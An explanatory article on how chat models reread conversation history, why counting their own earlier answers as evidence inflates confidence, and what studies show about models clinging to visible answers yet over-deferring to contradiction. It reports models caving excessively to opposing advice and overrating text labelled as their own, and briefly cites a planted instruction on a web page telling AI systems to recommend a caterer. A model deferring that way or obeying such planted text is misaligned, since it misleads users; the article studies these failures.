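# Conversation history as unverified evidence in long AI dialogues

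## What a model reads when it continues a conversation

In a dialogue with an AI chatbot, the conversation history is the text of all earlier turns, which the language model behind the chatbot receives again each time it answers. The history includes the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own earlier answers, which vary in quality. The model may have taken one answer from a page it had just read and produced the next from an uncertain recollection of its training data. The transcript seldom shows how the model arrived at an answer, or whether anyone ran a check that would probably have exposed a mistake. At turn 12, the model may therefore build on an unsupported figure from turn 2.

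### Continuing a text

A language model continues text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, numerical parameters that stay fixed while people use it, so anything specific to one conversation has to come from the sequence.

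Developers call that sequence the context, and the most a model can take in at once is its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its documentation for developers who use Claude, describes the window as a "working memory", separate from the large body of text used in training. Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, and older ones take 200,000. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect known as context rot, so a bigger window doesn't guarantee a better answer.

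With older Claude models, a developer could write the beginning of an answer and the model would continue it. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the user asks for the Latin for ant and offers three options, and the developer starts the model's answer with "The answer is (". The model returns a single letter, C, continuing the developer's words as if they were its own. Newer Claude models reject an unfinished answer of this kind, but developers can still write complete earlier answers and put them into the history under the model's name.

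### Sending the transcript again

A model usually keeps nothing between one answer and the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier messages with the new one at the end. In Anthropic's sample code, a first request containing only "Hello, Claude" uses 12 input tokens. The follow-up, which contains that greeting, the model's "Hello!" and a new question, uses 30.

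Several services now hide this step. OpenAI's stored responses let a developer send only the new message and a reference to the previous answer, though OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input. Google stores the history by default in the interface it now recommends for Gemini models. Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. These arrangements change where the transcript is kept and who fetches it, but the model still has to read it.

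Features marketed as "memory" work in much the same way. Anthropic's memory tool, for instance, lets Claude write notes to files and look them up later. When Claude looks up a note, the note is added to the context as text, like the rest of the conversation.

The history reaches the model as one long sequence. Role markers, which are special tokens at the start of each message, indicate who wrote it. The system role carries the developer's instructions, the user role carries what the person typed, and the assistant role carries the model's answers. Results from tools the model can call, such as a search engine or a calculator, often have their own role. An assistant turn is a stretch of the history under the assistant marker, whether the model wrote it or a developer inserted it. An external source is anything in the context that the model did not write, such as a user's statement or a search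 result.

The labels are less consistent in practice than this suggests. In Google's *Thought signatures*, a guide to multi-step conversations with Gemini, the same flight information from a tool appears under a user marker in one message format and a tool marker in another. Anthropic places tool results inside user messages, in a specially tagged block, and its *Preserved thinking* advises that a file the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust should go only in such a block. Models may not register these markers reliably, and even if they did, the markers would show only who was speaking. That leaves open most of the question of how far to trust the assistant's own statements.

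### One sentence, several origins

"The hall seats 400" is a claim in the narrow sense, a single statement that can be true or false on its own. It can enter a transcript in at least six ways.

| Kind of content | How the claim might get there | Usual marker |
|---|---|---|
| User testimony | The user went to a concert in the hall and remembers the number | User |
| Pasted document | The user copies in the text of a brochure | User |
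| Tool result | A web search returns the venue's page | Tool, or a tagged block in a user message |
| Statement from trained knowledge | The model produces the number from its weights | Assistant |
| Inference | The model reads a seating plan and multiplies 20 rows by 20 seats | Assistant |
| Summary | A model condenses older turns and keeps the number | Often assistant |

The wording of an answer does little to show whether the model looked it up or guessed. Suppose that in one conversation the model searches the web, opens the venue's page and answers, "The hall seats 400." In another it has no search tool, produces a plausible number from its weights and gives the same answer, under the same marker. A reader could scroll up and find the page only in the first conversation. In the second, the model could have shown the difference by writing "probably around 400," but the format doesn't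 require it to hedge.

For example, a conversation history in OpenAI's sample code, written to explain something else, opens with an assistant message saying that it will inspect the logs. The next assistant message reads "Root cause: cache invalidation race." The user then asks for a plan to fix the fault. The history contains no logs and no tool call that could have fetched them, so a model that receives it cannot tell whether the inspection took place. OpenAI labels the first message "commentary" and the second "final answer", but these labels only show which stage of the work each message belongs to, not what the diagnosis is based on.

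A single answer can also mix different kinds of claims. In Google's flight example, the user asks the model to check a flight and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The tool returns a delayed departure time of 12 PM, and the model books the taxi for 10 AM. If the model then tells the user "your flight leaves at 12 and your taxi comes at 10", the first half repeats a tool result and the second half depends on an inference from it. If the airline moves the flight again, both halves go out of date, though only the first mentions the flight.

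### What drops out along the way

A later reader could sometimes tell where a claim came from by the material around it, but applications tend to remove that material first.

Most current models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer. A model might note there that it only vaguely recalls the hall and that 400 is a fair estimate, then answer just "400". Whether the note reaches later turns depends on the model. OpenAI leaves reasoning from earlier turns out of the context by default for models older than GPT-5.6, while the GPT-5.6 models receive whatever reasoning is still available. Anthropic's older models also lose their earlier reasoning at each new turn, while the newer ones, from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward, keep it by default. Google gives the developer an encrypted version of Gemini's reasoning to send back with the history. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight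 models, illustrates the older pattern, in which reasoning is kept through the tool calls of one turn and dropped before the next.

Even where reasoning persists, it is easily lost. Anthropic ties each block of reasoning to the exact text before it, to the model and in some cases to the customer's account. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, Opus cannot read Fable's reasoning, so it answers without that reasoning. OpenAI also drops reasoning when a conversation switches to another family of models and, from GPT-6.2 on, when someone rewrites an earlier part of the history. The visible answers remain in the transcript, so the new model finds "The hall seats 400" under its own marker, without the doubt expressed in the reasoning. A person cannot easily recover that doubt either, since OpenAI does not return the raw text of its models' reasoning.

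Tool results take up a lot of room, so they are also early candidates for removal. Models typically read the full history, including their own replies, as Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, but coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor discard tool outputs and reasoning or move them elsewhere. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that does this. By default, it starts once the input passes 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with a note that something was removed, leaving the model's own text in place. Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude no longer needs an old file or search result once it has processed it. That is reasonable for continuing the task, but it makes the work harder to check, because the transcript keeps the model's reading of the file and not the file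 itself. Developers can exempt particular tools. When the memory tool is on, Claude gets a warning beforehand and can save important information, though it decides what is important and how to word it.

When a conversation approaches a set length, many applications have a model summarize the older turns and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the summary replaces the messages it covers, and developers can choose to keep recent turns word for word. Another version, in Anthropic's software kit, replaces the entire history. The company's example starts with more than fifty exchanges about a set of files and ends with one message of two or three thousand tokens, placed under the assistant marker, which includes the finding "Test coverage at 67%". The model may have run the tests to get that figure or copied it from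 an old readme file, and the summary reads the same in both cases. The standard instruction for writing these summaries covers decisions and the reasons for them, failed approaches and promises to the user, but not where a fact came from or whether anyone confirmed it. Summaries can also lose hedges that the model wrote at the time.

OpenAI carries the older part of the conversation forward as an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

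### The hall that seats 400

The following example combines these points in a conversation with no missing text. A user plans an event in a hired hall with help from a chat model. Each turn is one exchange, so turn 2 is the user's second message and the model's answer.

At turn 2 the model says, from memory, that the hall seats 400. It has looked nothing up. At turn 5 it draws up a catering budget at £30 a head:

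400 × £30 = £12,000

The multiplication is correct. At turn 9 the user pastes in the venue's own page, and the capacity on it is 340. At turn 12 the user asks for a ticket price that will cover the catering. The right catering figure is now

340 × £30 = £10,200

The whole conversation fits easily into the context window, so no software has cleared or summarised any of it. At turn 12, the context contains 400 and £12,000 in the model's earlier answers, and 340 in the pasted page. The new total, £10,200, doesn't appear anywhere, so the model has to calculate it, whereas it can copy the old total.

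The ticket price is an awkward test of whether the model has done so. If every seat sells and every guest eats, the correct price is £10,200 ÷ 340, or £30. A model that takes the new number of seats but keeps the old total divides £12,000 by 340 and gets about £35.29, a visibly odd price that overcharges each guest by more than £5. A model that ignores the venue's page divides £12,000 by 400 and also gets £30, but its budget still includes sixty meals too many, at a cost of £1,800.

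The venue's page could also be wrong. It might be out of date, or give the capacity for dinner at round tables when the user wants rows of chairs. But the people who run the hall have reason to know its size, and if its capacity were different, their page would probably show that different number. Roughly, a claim counts as verified when it has passed a check it would probably have failed if it were false, and the answer at turn 2 had passed no such check.

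The example raises three questions. How much weight did "400" deserve at turn 5, when the model's own earlier answer was the only relevant information in the conversation? Will the model drop that figure at turn 12, now that the venue's page is in the context? If it does, will it also drop the £12,000, which nobody has contradicted but which no longer has any support?

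## When an earlier answer is evidence and when it is only repetition

At turn 5 of the hall example, the only information in the conversation about the hall's size was the model's own statement from turn 2 that it seats 400. There is a short argument that rereading this statement should not make the model any surer of it:

1. An answer computed only from some information E adds nothing to E.
2. Models compute most assistant turns from their trained knowledge and from text that is still in the context.
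3. So rereading those turns should not raise a model's confidence in the claims they contain.

The earlier answer can still have value despite this argument. If the model had decent grounds for 400 at turn 2, it still has them at turn 5. But it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a further reason, because that counts the same grounds twice.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Probability theory gives the first premise an exact form. Let H be a hypothesis, say that the hall seats at least 400 people. Let E be everything the model had to go on, and A the answer it gave. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. If A depends only on E, then

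P(H | E, A) = P(H | E)

This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(H | E, A) = P(H | E) × P(A | E, H) ÷ P(A | E)

Given E, the model is equally likely to give answer A whether the hall is large or small, because E is its only source of information about the hall. So P(A | E, H) equals P(A | E), and the two terms cancel. This holds even though the software picks tokens partly at random, because the random numbers are unrelated to the hall.

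Now suppose a model is right 70% of the time on two-way questions, and that before it answers both options are equally likely. It answers "yes". The right confidence in "yes" is 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. If a second witness, equally reliable and with no access to the first, also said yes, the odds would rise by another factor of 7/3. A model that reads its own answer as such a witness makes the same adjustment:

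| Times counted | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 49 to 9 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 343 to 27 | 0.927 |

By the fifth count the figure is 0.986, though the model has received no new information about the hall since the first. The probability rises just as fast for wrong answers as for right ones. Of all the claims to which such a model assigns a probability of 0.927, only 70% are true. This is a standard for comparing models, and the next section covers how far real models depart from it.

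A reasoner can also become too confident in a conclusion by treating it as evidence. In *Thought* (1973), the philosopher Gilbert Harman considers a rule that lets a person accept anything more than 99% probable. In a big enough lottery, the rule lets someone accept that each participant will lose, even though these beliefs cannot all be true. The contradiction goes away if each accepted conclusion becomes evidence for the next one. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, 900 acceptances leave only 100 tickets, each with a 99% chance of losing, and the rule no longer applies. But the reasoner is now certain that the winner is among those 100 tickets, when the real chance is 10%. Going through the tickets in another order would have left a different 100. A model does something similar when it gives 400 as a likely figure at turn 2 and treats it as given at turn 5.

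### Earlier answers that do carry information

The formula assumes that the reader still has E and can infer as much from it as the model did when it gave the earlier answer. Either assumption can be false in a long dialogue.

Suppose a model opened a venue's page at turn 2 and reported the capacity, and the application later cleared the page to save room. The model's answer is now the only record of what the page said, so it counts as evidence. Its strength depends on how reliable the page was and how accurately the model copied it. If such pages are right 95% of the time and the model copies numbers correctly 98% of the time, the reported capacity is about 93% likely to be right.

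A reader with limited reasoning ability can also learn from an earlier answer when all the information behind it is still available. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from being told that 387 × 46 is 17,802, because the rules of arithmetic already settle it, but the answer saves a person or a model some work. Suppose an earlier count of seats came out of twenty pages of reasoning about an irregular floor plan, and the model now has to reply in one sentence. The old count is better evidence than a quick new look at the plan, but rereading it adds no further evidence. If careful counts of this kind are right 90% of the time, the probability that this one is right is still 0.90 after the fifth reading.

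Conversations that switch models are another exception. The earlier answers came from a model that may have been trained differently, so they may reflect facts that the new model's weights don't contain.

The user's silence about "400" over ten turns is some evidence that the figure is right, if the user knows the hall and would have spoken up about a mistake. A user hiring the hall for the first time would probably stay silent whether the figure was right or wrong.

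How much these exceptions matter depends on the application. In a chat without tools, nearly every assistant turn comes from trained knowledge and visible text, so the exceptions rarely apply. But when a coding agent has run hundreds of commands and lost most of the output, many of its earlier statements are the only surviving reports of what those commands returned, and a model that ignored them would lose evidence.

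### Votes among answers that cannot see one another

Two answers from one model can support each other if the model produced each without seeing the other. Majority voting relies on this: a developer asks the same question in several separate conversations and takes the most common answer. If each answer to a two-way question is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time with three answers, 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven.

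When all three answers agree, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 ÷ 0.370 ≈ 0.927

Three independent answers agree on only 37% of questions, so their agreement is informative. A model that rereads its own answer finds agreement every time, so that agreement adds no evidence. If the model counts its answer three times, it reaches the same estimate as it would from three independent answers, but that estimate is correct only if the answers are independent.

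The errors are not independent, since every sample comes from the same weights. If the training data contained an old brochure that gave the hall's capacity as 400, most samples will repeat it. Suppose that on half of all questions the samples always give the same answer, that on the other half they err independently, and that accuracy is 70% on each half. Three answers that agree are then right about 76% of the time, compared with 93% if all errors were independent. If the samples gave the same answer on every question, voting would leave accuracy at 70%, however many samples were drawn. Drawing many samples shows which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may be a common mistake. Asking a different model should help more, to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

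When a user asks again within the same conversation, the second answer is not independent of the first. If the user writes "are you sure?" at turn 7 and the model says 400 again, it generated that answer with the earlier one in its context. The user would learn more by asking in a new conversation without mentioning the number.

### What a check would have shown

Repetition cannot verify a claim, because verification requires a check that the claim would probably fail if it were false. The share of false claims that pass a check is therefore what matters most. Passing a check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the share of true claims that pass, divided by the share of false claims that pass. The table below assumes that confidence starts at 0.70 and that 95% of true claims pass.

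| False claims that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.98 |

Passing a check that nearly every claim passes provides almost no evidence that a claim is true, however thorough the check looks in the transcript. The definition sets the threshold for verification at about 50%, so a verified claim can still be quite doubtful. Verification is better treated as a matter of degree, and common checks vary a lot in strength.

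Recomputation checks a calculation but not its inputs. Working out 400 × £30 a second time would probably expose a multiplication error, but getting £12,000 again doesn't support the claim that the event needs 400 meals. The check is weaker when the old result is in view, because the model can copy it instead of redoing the calculation.

Rereading the same text can catch a misreading. If the venue's page lists 340 and the model read it as 430, going back to the page would probably reveal the error, but no amount of rereading would reveal a mistake by the venue. Rereading the model's own answer from turn 2 doesn't check the hall's capacity at all, because the transcript will contain "400" whatever the hall's size.

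A tool call is usually the strongest check available during a conversation, provided its result would be different if the claim were false. Running a program's tests meets this condition directly if the tests cover the fault in question. A web search is less reliable because several sites may have copied one outdated brochure, and a search for "hall seats 400" favours pages containing that number. If a search finds nothing or the tool returns an error, the claim is still unverified.

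How much a user's confirmation counts as evidence depends on what the user knows independently. If the model's answer gives a venue's capacity as 400 and that is wrong, the venue's manager would almost certainly notice, while someone who once went to a concert there might not. A user may also simply repeat the model's answer. For example, a user might read "400" at turn 2, repeat it to a colleague, and write "Yes, 400, as we said" at turn 6. The statement now appears under the user marker and looks like an external source, but the user got it from the model, so treating it as confirmation counts the same answer twice.

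Some checks fail because they depend on the claim they are supposed to test. Wright (2003), in *Some Reflections on the Acquisition of Warrant by Inference*, describes someone who cannot tell twins apart by sight. Seeing a girl who looks like one twin, this person might conclude that she isn't the other, Jocelyn. The logic is valid, but the person needed some other reason to rule out Jocelyn before the girl's appearance could show which twin she was. A model would make a similar mistake with the catering budget if it "checked" the capacity by dividing the £12,000 total by £30 a head to get 400. The total was calculated from the capacity, so the division would return the model's original figure whatever that figure was.

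### Forgetting the reasons and keeping the conclusion

People also rely on conclusions whose grounds they have forgotten, and philosophers have long argued about whether they should. Doyle (1992) contrasts two positions in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*. On the foundations approach, a rational agent holds a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence approach, the agent judges a belief by how well it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of where the belief came from.

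Harman defended a version of the coherence approach in *Change in View* (1986). He argued that people seldom remember why they came to believe something, and that they shouldn't try to keep track, because the records would take up room and attention they need for other things. In one of his examples, a student named Karen receives aptitude test results that show little talent for history. She had done well in history, so she concludes that her course must have been easy. Later she learns that the results belonged to someone else. On the foundations approach, she has to give up the belief about the course unless she has other grounds for it. Harman thinks she may keep it unless she is aware that it rested on the bad report.

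Harman's argument depends on how hard the alternative would be. *Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) warns against concluding that one method is rational because the other is too hard. The argument is weaker still for a chat system, because a computer can easily store a short note on where a number came from, though reading many such notes takes up some of the context window. A later section describes systems that keep such records.

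The worry about clutter is still useful for deciding what to drop. Harman (1984) points out that nobody needs to store the belief that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, because it follows obviously from things they already believe. Similarly, an application short of space could drop the £12,000 and keep the two numbers behind it, since the model can multiply them again. However, the model cannot work out where the 400 came from. Software that clears old search results but keeps the model's conclusions therefore drops the wrong material, unless the model can fetch the page again.

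Tyler Burge, another philosopher, supplies a better standard for rereading an old answer. In a long proof, a mathematician relies at step 40 on a result from step 3 without going through step 3 again. Burge argued in the 1990s that memory in such cases only preserves the result's warrant, meaning whatever made it reasonable to hold, and adds none of its own. This agrees with the formula above, and it also rules out the opposite mistake of marking down a claim merely because it is old. A claim that deserved 0.70 confidence at turn 2 still deserves 0.70 at turn 5.

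A transcript falls short of this standard because it preserves the wording of a claim better than the grounds for it. Reading one is therefore more like finding an old note in one's own handwriting than like remembering, since the note might record either a careful measurement or a casual estimate.

Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. In Alvin Goldman's best-known example, Sally read about the health benefits of broccoli in a respectable newspaper but has forgotten where. Most people would say she is still justified in believing what she read. But someone else might have read the same thing in a disreputable tabloid and also forgotten the source, and nothing in their minds would now distinguish the two readers. One response is that justification depends only on present evidence, which puts both readers in the same position. Another appeals to entitlement, which the Internet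 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes as a right to hold a belief without available evidence, often depending on facts outside the person's own reasoning. On that account, Sally may be entitled to her belief while the tabloid reader is not.

For a model deciding how far to rely on "The hall seats 400", the second response may be true and still not help, because the model can't see which history it is dealing with. The best it can do is average over them. Suppose the figure has a 30% chance of coming from a page that the application has since cleared, in which case it is right 95% of the time, and a 70% chance of coming from the model's weights, in which case it is right 70% of the time:

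0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.775

A confidence of 0.775 is reasonable for a reader who cannot find out where a figure came from, but it is too low if the figure was copied from the page and too high if it was recalled from training. Even a one-word note of the source would let the model use the right confidence.

### Authority to instruct is a separate matter

How much to believe a message is a separate question from whether to obey it, though the same role markers are relevant to both. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is mainly about obedience. It ranks instructions in a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a framework for deciding "which instructions should apply".

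The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, developers, users and a set of weak defaults. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text come last, under the heading "No Authority". The current version, dated October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with an earlier version and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

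A message without authority can still be excellent evidence. The 2025 text tells models to treat instructions inside a tool result as "information rather than instructions". If the venue's page told AI systems to recommend the hall's own caterer, the model should not act on that instruction, but it could still take the hall's capacity from the page. A user has authority over the task but not over the facts. If the user writes "budget for 400 anyway", the model should do so, perhaps with a warning, but it should treat "the hall seats 400" as testimony and weigh it against the page.

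Rules that work well for instructions can go wrong when a model applies them to facts. In the 2025 text, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. That makes sense when someone changes their mind about the menu, but a factual statement isn't more reliable because it came later. The venue's 340 should replace the model's 400 because the venue is better placed to know. If the model said 400 again at turn 10, its being newer would be no reason to prefer it. The text also says that a random web page "should not be trusted at all", in a passage about whether to follow instructions found there. Applied to facts, that advice would rule out much of what a search engine returns.

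OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The October version of the Model Spec added a subsection on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. An earlier exchange is often good evidence of intentions and preferences, since people usually know what they want. It is weaker evidence about a building that neither the user nor the model has measured.

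At turn 12, the chain of command doesn't help the model choose between the two capacities. The 400 is in an assistant message and the 340 is in pasted text. Neither has any authority, so the model has to decide on the evidence.

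## How models weigh their own answer against an outside source

At turn 12 of the hall example, the evidence favours the venue's 340 over the model's own 400, but a model may not weigh the two figures correctly. Experiments on simpler choices have found that models hold on to an answer more firmly when they can see that they gave it, but also give way too easily when another source contradicts them.

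### A first answer, visible or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested models on the latitudes of cities. Each question gave the model two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model picked one. A second message then offered advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the model's choice, opposed it or was blank, and the model then gave a final answer. The transcript included the model's first answer in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the other half.

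Researchers can hide a language model's earlier answer from it by editing the transcript, whereas they can't make a person forget a choice they have just made. The researchers also recorded the probability the model initially gave each option, so they knew its initial confidence even when it could no longer see its answer. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

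In the July 2025 preprint (a 2026 version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. After opposing advice, it switched in 39.2% of cases when the answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or was blank.

Sticking to an answer after blank advice isn't a mistake in itself. When Gemma couldn't see its answer, it sometimes picked the other option only because the software chooses tokens partly at random, which is no reason to prefer the new pick. The problem is that seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, even though the answer contained no new information about the city. A rise of that size would take an answer that deserved 0.70 confidence to 0.91, which is what a reader would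 get by counting the same answer between two and three times.

Psychologists call the human equivalent choice-supportive bias, the tendency to view an option more favourably after choosing it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* covers 19 models and reports signs of this bias in tasks adapted from human experiments on memory and evaluation.

Gemma was evidently reading the question again, rather than just copying its old answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but its real answers in only 8.8%. The researchers also tested whether Gemma favored its visible answers because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented some cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that both the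 answer and the facts were in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when it was visible (17.2% of cases) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

The gap disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own. The control is imperfect because the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. Still, the result is the opposite of what the evidence justifies, since only another model's answer could have added information.

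### How far disagreement should move a model

To judge the response to advice, the researchers compared it with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Let c be the model's initial confidence in its answer and q the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, the probability that the model's answer is right becomes

c(1 − q) ÷ [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

The numerator is the chance that the model is right and the adviser is wrong. The denominator adds to this the chance that the model is wrong and the adviser is right. If the adviser agrees with the model, q and 1 − q swap. Blank advice leaves confidence at c.

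The result falls below one half only when q is greater than c. An ideal observer therefore switches only if the adviser is more reliable than the observer is confident. With its own answer hidden, Gemma switched much more readily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
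| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On a two-way question, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its opinion should not affect the model's answer. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed an answer in which it had, say, 0.70 confidence.

Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Suppose a model has 0.70 confidence in its answer and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees. The formula gives 0.61, so the model should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large takes its confidence to about 0.46, so the model switches. The ratio was 3.40 for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agreeing advice had roughly the right effect, with a ratio of 1.10 for the smaller Gemma.

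A model can be both stubborn and oversensitive because different parts of the context trigger each tendency. Seeing its earlier answer raises the model's confidence, and a contradiction then lowers it too far. After subtracting the boost from the visible answer, the researchers found that opposing advice still moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence twice as far as it should have. The larger effect determines whether the model ends up overconfident or underconfident. The figures below show the average gap between a model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal observer's. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

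| Model | Blank advice, answer visible | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.210 | −0.300 | +0.086 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.144 | −0.338 | +0.007 |
| GPT-4o | +0.136 | −0.312 | −0.250 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly calibrated in the last column only because two large errors cancel out. GPT-4o shows both errors more clearly. When it could see its own answer, it changed that answer in 0.7% of cases after blank advice and in 83.8% after opposing advice. A user might therefore find GPT-4o very hard or very easy to sway, depending on whether they only asked it to reconsider or also suggested a different answer.

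The causes are less certain. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models treat a visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that produced it, and tend to stay consistent with it. They think training on human preferences may explain why the models overreact to contradiction, since it can reward deference. But deference alone should also make models overrate agreement, and these models barely did.

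The setup limits how far these results apply to ordinary conversations. The adviser was fictitious, so its accuracy was only a number in the prompt. It gave no reasons, and the model could not check its answer. The prompt also said that the adviser had trained on the same data, so the two might make the same mistakes, but the formula treats their errors as independent. If the errors overlap, the formula gives too little weight to disagreement from a more accurate adviser and too much to disagreement from a less accurate one. Some of the excess might then be reasonable, but switching to the answer of an adviser no better than a coin toss would be even harder to justify.

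Multiple-choice questions also prevent a model from saying that its earlier figure was a guess, asking where the new one came from, or looking it up. The researchers found a similar pattern in four-option trivia and maths questions, but these had the same restriction. At turn 12, no one tells the model how accurate the venue's page is, so it has to estimate the page's reliability before weighing the page against its own answer. The latitude task did not test that ability.

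### Whose name is on the answer

Several studies from 2026 kept the content fixed and changed only who it was attributed to. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models a question and a proposed answer, putting the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message. They then asked how confident each model was that the answer was right. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

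The difference depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, it averaged 0.158 when they used the probability of the word "true", 0.181 when the model gave a percentage and 0.268 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The difference also varied a lot between models. On the scale of phrases, it was 0.461 for Qwen3 30B and 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B.

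Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options in turn, so the boost in confidence applied to wrong answers as well as right ones. They propose a simple fix: move the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This brought confidence closer to accuracy. Much of the gain may come from making the models less sure, since three of every four options were wrong and the models were already overconfident. The method would be less useful for a model that underrates its answers. In their results, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had a much larger effect on miscalibration than the chat format, which includes the assistant marker.

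*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar effect on moral dilemmas, where there is no agreed right answer. Models committed to a view more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment. A view attributed to the user had less influence, and one attributed to another AI had less still. In a smaller test on 20 dilemmas, the effect came from the word "your" and not from the accompanying instruction, "Note that". But the differences between sources were much smaller in the five newer models. If the same is true of factual questions, figures from older models will overstate the problem in current ones.

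Attributing an argument to the model can also make it more likely to change its answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models read an argument against an answer they had given. One version of the prompt gave no source for the argument, and another said that the model had written it in an earlier session. Attributing it to the model raised the share of changed answers by an average of 7.1 percentage points across seven models. The effect was positive for every model, but only 0.9 points for Gemma 4 26B and 0.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. Together, the studies suggest that models give extra weight to text labelled as theirs, whichever side it supports. In a long dialogue, this could make a model defend its figure of 400, or abandon a sound figure because an earlier turn contains a poor argument against it.

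### Text that fits the question

A model might also prefer its earlier answer because it is easier to use than the outside source, not because the model wrote it. Suppose a user asks how many people a hall seats, and the model replies, "The hall seats 400." That sentence answers the question directly. The venue wrote its page for anyone who might hire the room, and the capacity may be in a table beside the opening hours.

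In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave older models two passages with each question, one written by a language model and one retrieved from Wikipedia. Both were about 100 words long and appeared in random order. The researchers kept only questions for which exactly one passage led to the correct answer. GPT-4 answered 91.34% of the Natural Questions items correctly when the generated passage was right, but only 17.69% when the retrieved passage was right.

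Their measure of this preference is called DiffGR. Let g be the share of final answers that match the answer from the generated passage alone, and r the share that match the answer from the retrieved passage alone:

DiffGR = (g − r) ÷ (g + r)

A DiffGR score of 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means that it always follows the retrieved one. On one set of questions where the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage 67.83% of the time and the retrieved one 12.91% of the time, which gives a score of 0.68 when the ideal was −1. This set excluded questions where either passage agreed with the answer GPT-3.5 gave without any passage, so a match with its trained knowledge does not explain its preference for the generated text.

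Tan and colleagues found two better explanations. Generated passages shared more words with the question, with an average overlap of 0.37 against 0.18 for retrieved passages on a set of trivia questions, and models preferred generated passages more strongly where this difference was larger. Generated passages were also complete, while the retrieval system cut Wikipedia articles into pieces of fixed length. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, DiffGR fell from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B. Models also preferred passages written by other language models, though usually less strongly than their own.

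The prompt did not present the generated passage as the reader's own earlier turn, so this experiment provides little evidence about ownership. But it reveals a problem for studies that compare a model's real answers with real documents, because the answers will usually fit the question better. Moving identical text between roles, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

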